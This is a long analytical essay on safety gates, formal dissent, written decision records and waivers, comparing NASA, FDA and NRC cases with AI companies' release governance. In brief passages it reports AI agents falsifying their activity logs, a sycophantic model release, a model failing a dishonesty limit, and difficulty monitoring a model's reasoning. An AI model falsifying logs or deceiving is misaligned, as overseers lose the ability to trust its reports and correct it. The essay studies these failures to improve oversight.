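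OpenAI promised to change this by treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but the announcement leaves open how much unease is enough to block a launch and who decides. Until OpenAI settles both questions, it could again launch a model despite its testers' unease.

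### NASA's formal dissent

NASA's rules for spaceflight programmes require managers to answer an objection. A team member who disagrees with a decision can come to agree with it, support it while still disagreeing, or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write a document that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told. Whoever decides must record the decision and send it to the dissenter, who can appeal up to the administrator, the head of the agency.

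Writing the document together takes effort, but it shows both sides exactly where they disagree. It also stops a manager from passing a weak version of the objection upwards.

NASA also keeps its technical authority separate from its programme managers. The engineers, safety specialists and medical officers responsible for technical standards report through their own chain, with funding that the programme doesn't control. NASA set this up after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003. During that flight, engineers asked for images of the shuttle's damaged wing, but managers did not obtain them. A manager who accepts a risk to a crew now needs both the technical authority's agreement and the consent of the astronauts or their representative.

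The procedure has a gap because it lets a manager who has told the next level up proceed "at risk" while a disagreement is still being escalated. This does little harm when the work is making a part that can be scrapped later, but it would make the dissent pointless if the work were a launch.

### Artemis II

NASA faced a public disagreement over Artemis II, its first mission to take astronauts around the Moon since Apollo. In 2022 the Orion capsule had flown the same kind of trip without a crew, and chunks of its heat shield broke off as it returned through the atmosphere. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) described two remedies that engineers were studying, a modified shield and a different path through the atmosphere. NASA chose the different path and decided to fly the shield already on the Artemis II capsule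 unchanged.

NASA's explanation of the damage gave critics a strong argument. Gas had built up inside the shield because its material, Avcoat, did not let enough escape. According to Wattles (2026), in *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*, about 6% of the first shield's surface was permeable, and that part did not crack. The Artemis II shield had no permeable areas because NASA had changed the design before it knew that permeability mattered.

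On 8 January 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, held a three-hour meeting to hear the objections. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had served on the independent review team, had serious doubts beforehand but was persuaded by the end of the meeting. Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, remained opposed, as did Dan Rasky, a heat protection specialist who had worked at NASA for more than 30 years.

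Camarda and Olivas disagreed about a computer program that predicts when Avcoat will crack. Camarda objected that a capsule fails when cracks grow, and the program can't predict how they grow. Olivas conceded this but pointed out that the program's predictions matched laboratory tests and that it had reproduced the cracking on the first flight. The match with the laboratory tests is the better argument, because engineers were trying to explain the first flight's damage, which made reproducing it a fairly easy test.

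People also disagreed about whether to test the new path without a crew first, as Camarda wanted. Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reports that Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer who had no part in NASA's investigation, put the chance of a heat shield failure between one in five and one in 50. NASA told its critics that changing how it made the shield would also have brought uncertainties. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, didn't fear for the crew but called the risk "moderate".

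As CNN reported, NASA cleared the heat shield before the launch on 1 April. The mission landed safely on 10 April, but that is weak evidence about who was right, because even by Pope's estimates the shield had an 80% to 98% chance of holding. The shield's condition is better evidence. NASA (2026) found that it had lost far less charred material than the first shield and had performed in line with the ground tests. NASA had predicted this, so the result supports its explanation of the earlier damage, though it doesn't show that the risk was small beforehand.

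The January meeting had strengths as a hearing. The head of the agency attended, critics could question the engineers, and at least one sceptic changed his mind on a technical point that he could explain. But the meeting came about a year after NASA had decided to keep the shield, and nine days before the rocket moved to the launchpad. Camarda told Wattles that he had spent months trying to get the agency's leaders to listen. Isaacman could still have stopped the launch, but by then a different shield would have meant a long delay. NASA's review team had examined the problem earlier, when changing course was easier.

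Accounts of the meeting also differ on whether it satisfied the critics. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reports that two concerned former astronauts appeared to accept the decision afterwards, but Wattles reported that Camarda still called the plan "crazy". Organisers may well mistake silence at the end of a long meeting for agreement, so it is safer to ask each objector for a final position in writing.

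### Channels for reporting a broken rule

Employees can face retaliation for objecting, so some AI companies promise to protect them. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promises protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's Raising Concerns policy also forbids retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline, and the *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee use that policy to report a suspected breach of the framework.

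These channels work best when someone has broken a rule. They would have been little use to the GPT-4o testers, who had no breach to report. An adviser who thinks a safeguard is too weak also has no breach to report if the chief executive has the authority to decide it is good enough. When a report is anonymous, an investigator may be unable to ask the engineer which test results looked wrong, and a manager can't easily reply. A company therefore also needs a procedure like NASA's, in which people disagree under their own names and expect a reply.

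### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Whether people use such channels depends on what they see happen to colleagues. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust that its work requires. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*,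 2026). In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company.

The researchers gave a different account for each case:

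- Korbak said the company told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said the company told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. According to Korbak and colleagues, he was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, had checked with his managers, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
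- Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking to *The Information*, a news site that had reported on the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni called the stated grounds a pretext and said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

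The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Wang accepts that she opened the message, and Korbak and Balesni accept that they talked a great deal to outsiders. They disagree about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers say it wrote its policies for the investigation as it went along. A dated copy of the rules and a list of the alleged breaches would do much to settle this, but neither side has published them. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public, but those reasons don't explain why OpenAI, by Korbak's account, gave him nothing in writing either.

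None of the three has said that OpenAI dismissed them for opposing a particular release, so this is not a clear case of a company punishing someone for trying to block one. The dismissals could still make future objections less likely. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are not neutral, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI is right about the breaches, because employees who can't tell which act broke the rules will probably avoid anything similar. This would also hurt outside evaluators, who depend on staff being willing to answer their questions.

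The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could point to the one that someone had broken. A company could also have a board committee review the evidence before it dismisses anyone whose job includes questioning releases. The review wouldn't protect people who had leaked secrets, but it would give their colleagues some reason to believe the company's account.

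### Telling consultation from a formality

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes conditions for a real challenge to a decision at an AI company. Someone must make the challenge before the decision, and that person's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. The record must show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge, and a warning must get a written answer.

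The dates of the objections and the decision are the easiest part to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about objections that a company records only after it has decided. Such records show that someone listened, but not that the objection could have changed the decision. Even a meeting before the signature can come too late if the alternatives have become very expensive. In the invented example, the launch is six days away. An objection on the first day leaves time to recheck the graders or prepare a smaller release, but by the fifth day the executive can do little except launch or postpone.

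Keeping pay independent of the decision is harder. Sponsors often pay the members of a monitoring committee, but the fee is the same whatever they recommend. At an AI company, many employees own shares and gain if a launch goes well, so almost no one inside is fully independent. The company can at least prevent the launch team from influencing the testers' bonuses and performance reviews. A panel made up only of outsiders would take longer to understand the evidence. Paul Hill, who led NASA's independent review, told the Planetary Society that his experts needed weeks to understand the heat shield fully, even with help from the agency's engineers.

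A written answer must address the specific objection. Suppose a tester points out that most of the 42 successful attacks used one simple trick, which anyone could post online. A useful reply would state whether engineers had checked the pattern, what they found, and why the executive still wanted to launch. Saying that the company has "carefully considered all views" would not help, because that reply would fit any objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the challenger's name out of the public summary, so that a junior employee can object without being punished for it later.

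They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative figure a company could publish. Such figures are rare, and readers would need context to interpret them. A low count might mean that executives ignore their advisers, or that teams fix problems early because they expect hard questions. A company could also raise the count by including trivial changes, such as a reworded warning. It should therefore also publish the number of objections, and count launches that it stopped, delayed or restricted separately from those where it changed only the paperwork.

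## Write down the decision

A decision record should let someone who was not in the room work out what failed, who decided to go ahead, and why. Its most important readers are those who use it later, such as an engineer deciding about the next version or someone investigating an accident. They may be unable to ask the people involved, or may have reason to doubt what those people remember.

### What the record must hold

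The record should begin with the rule, copied word for word with its version and date, because companies rewrite their rules. Within a year, for example, xAI had dropped the limit on dishonesty that Grok Code Fast 1 failed to meet. The test result should appear next to the rule, with both the original and final counts if reviewers regraded it.

The record must also name the person who decided, not just "leadership", and give the date of the decision. The date lets readers check whether that person could have seen the results and the objections before deciding.

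The record should give reasons for the waiver that an auditor could test and find false. One such reason is "only 40 customers will have access, and we have verified who they are". A claim like "the benefits outweigh the risks" is too vague to check. The record should also quote each objection and answer it.

If the decision is to go ahead, the record lists the compensating measures and who is responsible for each. It also states when the waiver expires and what new evidence would reverse it sooner. The expiry date forces a new decision even if nobody raises the subject. The decider should choose the reversal conditions before the launch, because afterwards they may be inclined to defend their decision.

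A refusal needs a record too. Without one, the team may not know what it has to fix, and another manager may grant the same request without learning that a colleague turned it down.

### The eteplirsen memos

After the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved eteplirsen in September 2016, it published an unusually full record of the decision. Eteplirsen is a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that affects about one boy in 3,600 and usually kills in the teens, twenties or thirties. Patients' muscles make almost none of a protein called dystrophin. The drug, from the company Sarepta, is intended for about 13% of patients and is meant to make their muscles produce a shortened form of the protein.

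The FDA's reviewers unanimously recommended against approving eteplirsen. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled them, and Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, appealed. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, reconstructed the dispute in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016), which the FDA released with Unger's appeal and Woodcock's decision memo.

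The rule was accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a laboratory measurement if the drug's effect on that measurement is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. No regulation defines "reasonably likely". The result came from 12 patients. After 48 weeks on the drug, their dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal amount, depending on how analysts treated readings too low to measure reliably.

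Both sides agreed that dystrophin was the right thing to measure, that this comparison was well controlled and that the increase was statistically significant. They disagreed about whether such a small increase was likely to help patients. According to *Exondys Approval*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet that uses eteplirsen's brand name, Unger thought patients would need dystrophin levels of at least 10% of normal. Woodcock rejected any such threshold. Her memo reviews earlier studies in which patients with levels between 3% and 10% had disease ranging from severe to mild. This is a fair argument against a 10% cut-off, but it gives less support to eteplirsen, because none of the 12 patients reached 2%.

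A reader can also check one memo against the other. Woodcock wrote that only two of the 12 patients reached a level above 1%. Unger replied that this was the final level, not the change. His table shows that one patient rose from 0.24% to 1.57% and the other from 0.17% to 1.02%, so the drug added more than one percentage point in only one patient. Both statements are true, but the change is the better measure of the drug's effect.

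The dates reveal more about the process than either memo does:

| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April | Outside advisers vote 7 to 6 against accelerated approval |
| 4 May | Woodcock tells the reviewers she intends to approve the drug, before seeing their draft reviews |
| 3 June | Woodcock writes to Sarepta that it can expect approval within four business days of sending new data, if the data show a meaningful increase |
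| 27 June | Sarepta sends the data, which are disappointing |
| 11 July | Woodcock circulates a draft of her decision memo |
| 14 July | Woodcock finalises the memo |
| 16 July | Unger finalises his own memo |
| 18 July | Unger appeals |
| 8 August | Borio reports to the commissioner, Robert Califf |
| 16 September | Califf defers to Woodcock |
| 19 September | The FDA approves the drug |

Woodcock wrote in her memo of 14 July that she had read Unger's memo, which he did not finish until two days later. She told the appeal board that she already knew his views, and Borio thought she had seen a draft, so the error probably changed nothing.

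The reviewers' silence in July matters more. Woodcock's draft contained reasoning that some of them had never seen, and they had three days to respond. Only three people commented, and only one, John Jenkins, criticised her reasoning. Another reviewer, who knew the scientific literature well, told the board that commenting had seemed pointless because Woodcock had already decided. A file can therefore contain many objections and still omit those that reviewers saw no point in raising.

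Woodcock also gave the board a financial reason for approval. She said Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and its similar drugs without approval. Her decision memo, however, bases the approval on the dystrophin data. Her remark doesn't prove that money decided the matter, and the board believed she had acted with "the best of intentions". But a decider who has weighed a company's finances should include them in the written grounds, so that others can judge how much they counted.

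The appeal did not settle the science either, because Borio's board could review only the procedure. It found that Unger had had a fair chance to make his case and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence, though it feared that her early involvement had discouraged debate. It also pointed out that only Woodcock had reviewed Unger's objections, and that she had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". She and Unger had agreed to skip an expert panel, which could have added 50 business days and which neither expected to change her mind. The board urged Califf to review the evidence himself or to appoint experts. Borio added her own opinion that the data were inadequate.

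Califf did not overrule Woodcock. He said he lacked the technical expertise, and Pink Sheet reported that he also did not want a political appointee interfering in drug approvals. That is a respectable reason, but as a result nobody independent of the dispute ruled on whether the drug was likely to work. Without the published memos, outsiders would have known that the FDA rejected its advisers' vote, but not that the appeal left the main question unanswered.

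### Elevidys

In 2024 the head of another FDA centre, Peter Marks, overruled reviewers on a second Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, the gene therapy Elevidys. This time the confirmatory trial, meant to show that the treatment helped patients, had already failed. Pink Sheet's *Déjà Vu* reports that the failure convinced the reviewers that Elevidys had not shown a clinical benefit. Marks cited the totality of the evidence and granted full approval. The FDA also granted accelerated approval for use in patients who could no longer walk.

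One failed trial doesn't prove that a treatment is useless, and an official may have good reasons to look at everything else. But if people approve a product on condition that a later trial confirms its benefit, they should write down at the time what they will do if the trial fails. Unger had warned about this in his eteplirsen appeal. By his account, the FDA had never managed to take a drug off the market because its maker failed to confirm the benefit. (It did so in 2023 with Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births.)

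### Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a similar exception in 2001 and did not fully explain it in writing for a year. That August, it had asked the nuclear plants most at risk to check by 31 December for cracks in the reactor head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down to refuel at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down sooner, then compromised and let it run until 16 February. In return, the company agreed to run the reactor slightly cooler and keep backup safety equipment available.

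In March, workers found a cavity about six inches deep in the reactor head. Acid in the cooling water had eaten through the steel, and only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining held, and nobody was hurt.

The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had no guidance on when to order a plant to shut down. Staff had instead used the guidance for licence changes, had not always followed it, and had mostly failed to document how they applied it.

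Staff set out their full reasoning only in December 2002, about a year after the decision and nine months after workers found the cavity. By then they knew how close the plant had come to a serious accident, and the Inspector General was investigating them. Even if they wrote honestly, a reader can't separate what they believed in 2001 from what they worked out later. A dated page from 2001 would have shown whether the safety case was written before the exception was granted, though not what everyone privately thought about cost.

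A better record would probably not have revealed the cavity. The acid had been eating away the metal for years, and the staff were worried about cracks, not corrosion on this scale. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading information about its earlier inspections. An inspection by the original deadline would have found the damage about two months sooner.

### What AI companies write down

OpenAI's records cover the test results and the reasons for a decision better than any disagreement about it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI compiles a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, with the results of the automated tests and anything that should affect how people interpret them. If the model needs safeguards, OpenAI also compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the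 remaining risk and any notable limitations. OpenAI also documents the group's decision and reasoning.

Neither report has a required place for objections or an expiry date. The closest thing to a reversal condition is OpenAI's note of what would undermine its case for accepting a risk. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to update another document, the Model Report for models covered by European law, if something such as further training or a serious incident seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk. Every six months, it will also decide whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip an update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

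The public gets less information. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the capability results, its reasons for releasing the model and any other deciding factors. For models above the High threshold, it also commits to publishing information about the safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, so outsiders may never learn whether leadership rejected it.

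Anthropic's Risk Reports set out the evidence about each model, the protections in place, the remaining risk and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Each report must also look back at the previous one and describe noteworthy cases in which protections differed, even temporarily, from what the company had said, and how this affected the level of risk. It must also discuss whether decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports still look reasonable. A company that expects to answer these questions in a few months has a reason to keep good notes when it makes each decision.

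This is the closest thing to a published list of waivers in either company's rules, but Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy. Readers may wait up to six months to learn of one, and the policy doesn't require the report to name whoever approved it. Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about redactions, since it promises to disclose that each one exists and aims to give a brief reason.

No AI company seems to have published a record of a failed gate, the override and who decided. xAI published a failing score without mentioning the limit. In 2024, Anthropic listed its departures from its first policy but did not name anyone who had approved them. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update comes closest, but OpenAI did not name who decided, and the testers' impressions were not a gate.

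Companies have some reason to be wary of naming people. Unger received 2,792 emails urging him to approve eteplirsen, and some messages to the FDA's reviewers were abusive. The risk of abuse is a good reason to leave junior staff's names out of the public version, but a weaker reason to leave out a chief executive's name, which is already public.

### A named person on every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that every consequential decision at an AI company should have a named owner, and that the company should complete a record of the decision before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It would also name anyone who overrode a warning, and someone would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would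 get a summary with the owner's name. The company could withhold details for a stated reason and period, but it could not hide the record's existence.

The proposal covers more than releases, because hundreds of earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make a release hard to stop. Recording all of these choices would take a lot of work, and the proposal doesn't clearly define "consequential". A company could sensibly start by recording failed gates, regraded results and rulings that a gate does not apply.

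It would also cover AI agents that keep working on a standing instruction. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. The system that monitors the agent, rather than the agent itself, would write the log, because the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 incident had falsified their activity logs.

Naming an owner could make people too cautious. If a company punishes whoever signed the waiver when an accident follows, its executives will learn to refuse anything risky, including releases that would have done more good than harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge the decision by what the owner knew at the time. The owner could defend a careful decision that turned out badly, but not one that ignored a warning without a written reason. This is fair in principle, though reviewers who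 know about the accident may find it hard to ignore.

The paper warns that a record only makes someone explain a decision. Unless the explanation can lead to a correction, a repair or a penalty, "the name is decoration". The eteplirsen record shows how hard it is to get more than an explanation. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that the FDA required Sarepta to run a new trial as a condition of the approval. Three years later that trial was behind schedule. The FDA raised concerns about it in a letter refusing to approve another Sarepta drug, golodirsen (Brennan, 2020, *Initial Golodirsen CRL Raises Alarms Over Eteplirsen Confirmatory Study*).

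Sarepta appealed and won. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Peter Stein, the official who granted the appeal, also criticised the company for not running the eteplirsen trial on time. The written condition had made the delay easy to prove, and officials raised it in a later decision, but the company lost only a few months as a result.

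Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to publish a name, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop. They want these details to distinguish a working system from one that exists only for show. They would accept an honest statement that a company has not yet stopped anything. Nobody has tried the scheme at an AI company, and the paper presents it as a starting point rather than a solution.

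### The invented example as a written record

If the company in the invented example refused to release its model, the record could fit on one page:

- Rule: Safeguard Standard, version 4, dated 3 February. In a test of 2,000 attack attempts, no more than 20 may succeed (1%).
- Result: On 12 March, 42 attempts succeeded (2.1%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 2.8%). Two graders who did not know the original marks then reread all 42, along with a random 200 of the 1,958 blocked attempts. They judged three of the 42 harmless and one of the 200 a success, which puts the estimated rate at about 2.4%. The model failed.
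- Decision: We will not release the model on 18 March.
- Decider: Helen Marsh, chief executive, 15 March.
- Grounds: Of the 42 successful attacks, 29 used one trick that a beginner could copy from a website. Engineers expect to fix this within three weeks. The current model has no urgent fault, so customers can keep using it.
- Objection: The head of sales wrote on 14 March that two customers have contracts starting on 18 March and that one of them may leave.
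- Answer: Both can use the current model free of charge until the new one is ready. We may still lose a customer, and I accept that.
- Measures until then: Only the 12 engineers repairing the safeguard may use the new model. The head of security controls access.
- Review date: 8 April.
- What would reverse this decision: A pass in a test with 2,000 new attacks, under the retest rule in version 4.

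For a limited waiver to be reasonable, the facts would have to be different. Suppose that 40 hospitals use the current model to check prescriptions, and that attackers have begun to exploit a security hole in it. The record would open with the same rule and result and continue:

- Decision: We will release the model on 18 March to these 40 hospitals only, although it failed. We waive the limit of 20 successful attacks for this release. We will not offer the model to anyone else or publish its weights.
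- Deciders: Helen Marsh, chief executive, accepts the residual risk. Paul Reyes, chair of the board's safety committee, agrees to the waiver. Both signed on 16 March, after reading the objections below.
- Grounds: The hole lets attackers read patients' files. The new model closes it, while repairing the old one would take four weeks. We have verified every hospital and expect few attacks from their staff, but we have no good estimate of how many. We do not claim that a rate of 2.1% is safe for a public release.
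- First objection: A tester, whose name the safety committee holds, wrote on 13 March that 29 of the successful attacks used one simple trick.
- Answer: On 15 March engineers added a filter that blocks all 29. We do not count this as a pass, because attackers may find variations.
- Second objection: The same tester asked why we do not switch the old model off and let pharmacists check prescriptions by hand until the repair is ready.
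- Answer: The hospitals told us that they could do this for two days but not for four weeks.
- Compensating measures: The head of security will have staff review every flagged conversation within an hour. The head of operations will keep an engineer on duty who can switch the model off within ten minutes.
- Expiry: Noon on 15 April, when the old model should be ready. Access ends automatically unless both deciders sign a new record.
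- What would reverse this decision sooner: One confirmed case in which the model gives a user dangerous help. The engineer on duty can then switch it off without asking anyone.

The company could publish either record almost in full. It would have to leave out how the trick works until engineers had fixed the weakness, and it should say that it left this out. The committee would keep the tester's name confidential.

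## Limit each waiver and count them all

In the invented example, the waiver for 40 hospitals runs out at noon on 15 April. Suppose the repair of the old model is then two weeks late. The hospitals still need the new model and nothing has gone wrong, so the two deciders sign again. In May a pharmacy chain with the same security hole asks for the same terms, and refusing would be hard to justify. By December, 900 organisations use the model that failed at 2.1%, under nine waivers that each have names, reasons and compensating measures. The company now treats 2.1% as good enough for general use, though nobody decided that it was.

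### The seals on Challenger's boosters

Space shuttle managers let a gate gradually weaken like this in the 1980s. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters in sections and sealed each joint against burning gas with two rubber O-rings, the second a backup. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the trouble to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. By the end of 1982 NASA accepted that it could not rely on the backup ring. Its rules required a backup, so a senior official signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight.

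Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the rings. When some came back scorched, engineers worked out how much damage a ring could take. They put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, but the gas eroded it too.

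In July Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Marshall defined this as an open problem that blocked launches until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for all six flights between 29 July 1985 and 12 January 1986. Five of the six flights had new erosion or signs that hot gas had reached a seal.

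Before each launch, technicians pumped air into the joint to check for leaks. Mulloy argued for flying because he believed that the old pressure had been too low to reveal a badly seated ring, and technicians had doubled it for the nozzle joints. But the air also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and both NASA and Thiokol knew that those holes let hot gas through. A measure meant to compensate for one fault was making another more common. After the change, 88% of flights had damage or leakage at a nozzle joint, up from 56%.

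NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. Yet Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, did not know about this constraint or the six waivers, according to the Rogers Commission. Neither did Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of the final readiness review, or Gene Thomas, the launch director.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the problem behind the constraint, although a task force was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. When Challenger launched five days later, the records showed no open constraint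 and no seventh waiver.

The constraint also left out joints it should have covered. It arose from a problem with the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, one of those between the booster's main sections. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not constrained the field joints as well. She pointed out that if the erosion forecast had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other. He replied that damage to a backup ring had been new, whereas damage to the first ring was familiar.

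### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and that flight had the worst leakage past a field-joint ring. In a bench test at 50°F, a squeezed ring had not sprung back into contact with the metal after ten minutes.

Thiokol's engineers took this to NASA in a conference call that evening, and Robert Lund, their vice president, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

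Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. The Rogers Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative.

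Mulloy did not tell Aldrich about the argument. No launch rule covered the temperature of the rings, so in Mulloy's view "there was no waiver required". Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its crew of seven died. Thomas later testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit.

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show that its motors were ready to fly. That night its managers had to try to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. The managers on the call had looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather. The pattern was much clearer when flights without damage were included. Field-joint seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made that comparison.

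### Drift or pressure?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened over those years the "normalization of deviance". Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers studied the damage, found grounds for accepting it and flew again. The safe return made that damage look normal, and they compared the next, slightly worse case with it instead of with the original design. Vaughan argued that this required no bad intent and very little rule-breaking, because granting a waiver was an approved procedure. Mulloy described it to the Commission in much the same way, treating a constraint as a requirement to present the data again before each flight.

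As with Artemis II, though, the safe returns were weak evidence. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called relying on them "a kind of Russian roulette". If each flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, six in a row would still have returned safely 53% of the time.

The main objection to Vaughan's reading is that several people knew the seals were dangerous. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that the nozzle failure could happen in a field joint and kill a crew. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the slow repair work with the word "HELP!" The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". If so, the final decision resulted more from managers overruling engineers under pressure than from a gradual change in what people saw as normal.

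Each reading is probably right about a different period. Even Boisjoly had been willing to fly in ordinary weather, because tests suggested that the backup ring would seal in the first moments after ignition. That fits Vaughan's account of the months of waivers. The objection fits the last night better, because the danger was obvious and the engineers had named a minimum launch temperature. The two problems need different remedies. Expiry dates and a fresh reviewer can interrupt a drift, but engineers overruled by their managers need a way to appeal to someone more senior, such as NASA's current dissent procedure.

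### Columbia's 3,233 waivers

Waivers had become routine by the time the shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that NASA was tracking 5,396 hazards on its list of critical parts. Of these, 4,222 were in the most serious class, in which a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of those (77%) had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, or at least 1,160, had gone ten years without a review.

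NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part. Some waivers were unavoidable, because a shuttle cannot have a backup wing, for example. But a permanent waiver is really a design decision, and filing thousands of them with the temporary exceptions makes it hard to find the problems that someone could fix. After an engine malfunction in 1999, an independent team warned NASA that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible" to managers (Kelly, 2005, *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*).

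The Board did not trace the accident to a particular waiver. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Managers knew that a large piece had also come off two flights earlier, and they launched the next mission on an argument that one of them later called "lousy". After that flight returned safely, they did not discuss the foam at Columbia's own readiness review. The waiver count is better evidence of how NASA handled known risks in general than of what destroyed Columbia.

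Over the next two years NASA reviewed every waiver of a shuttle requirement, critical or not, and cut the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Kelly reports that many of the discarded waivers covered parts that no longer flew, and that one type of problem could account for hundreds of entries. Managers could read the shorter list, though the cut did not make the shuttle proportionally safer.

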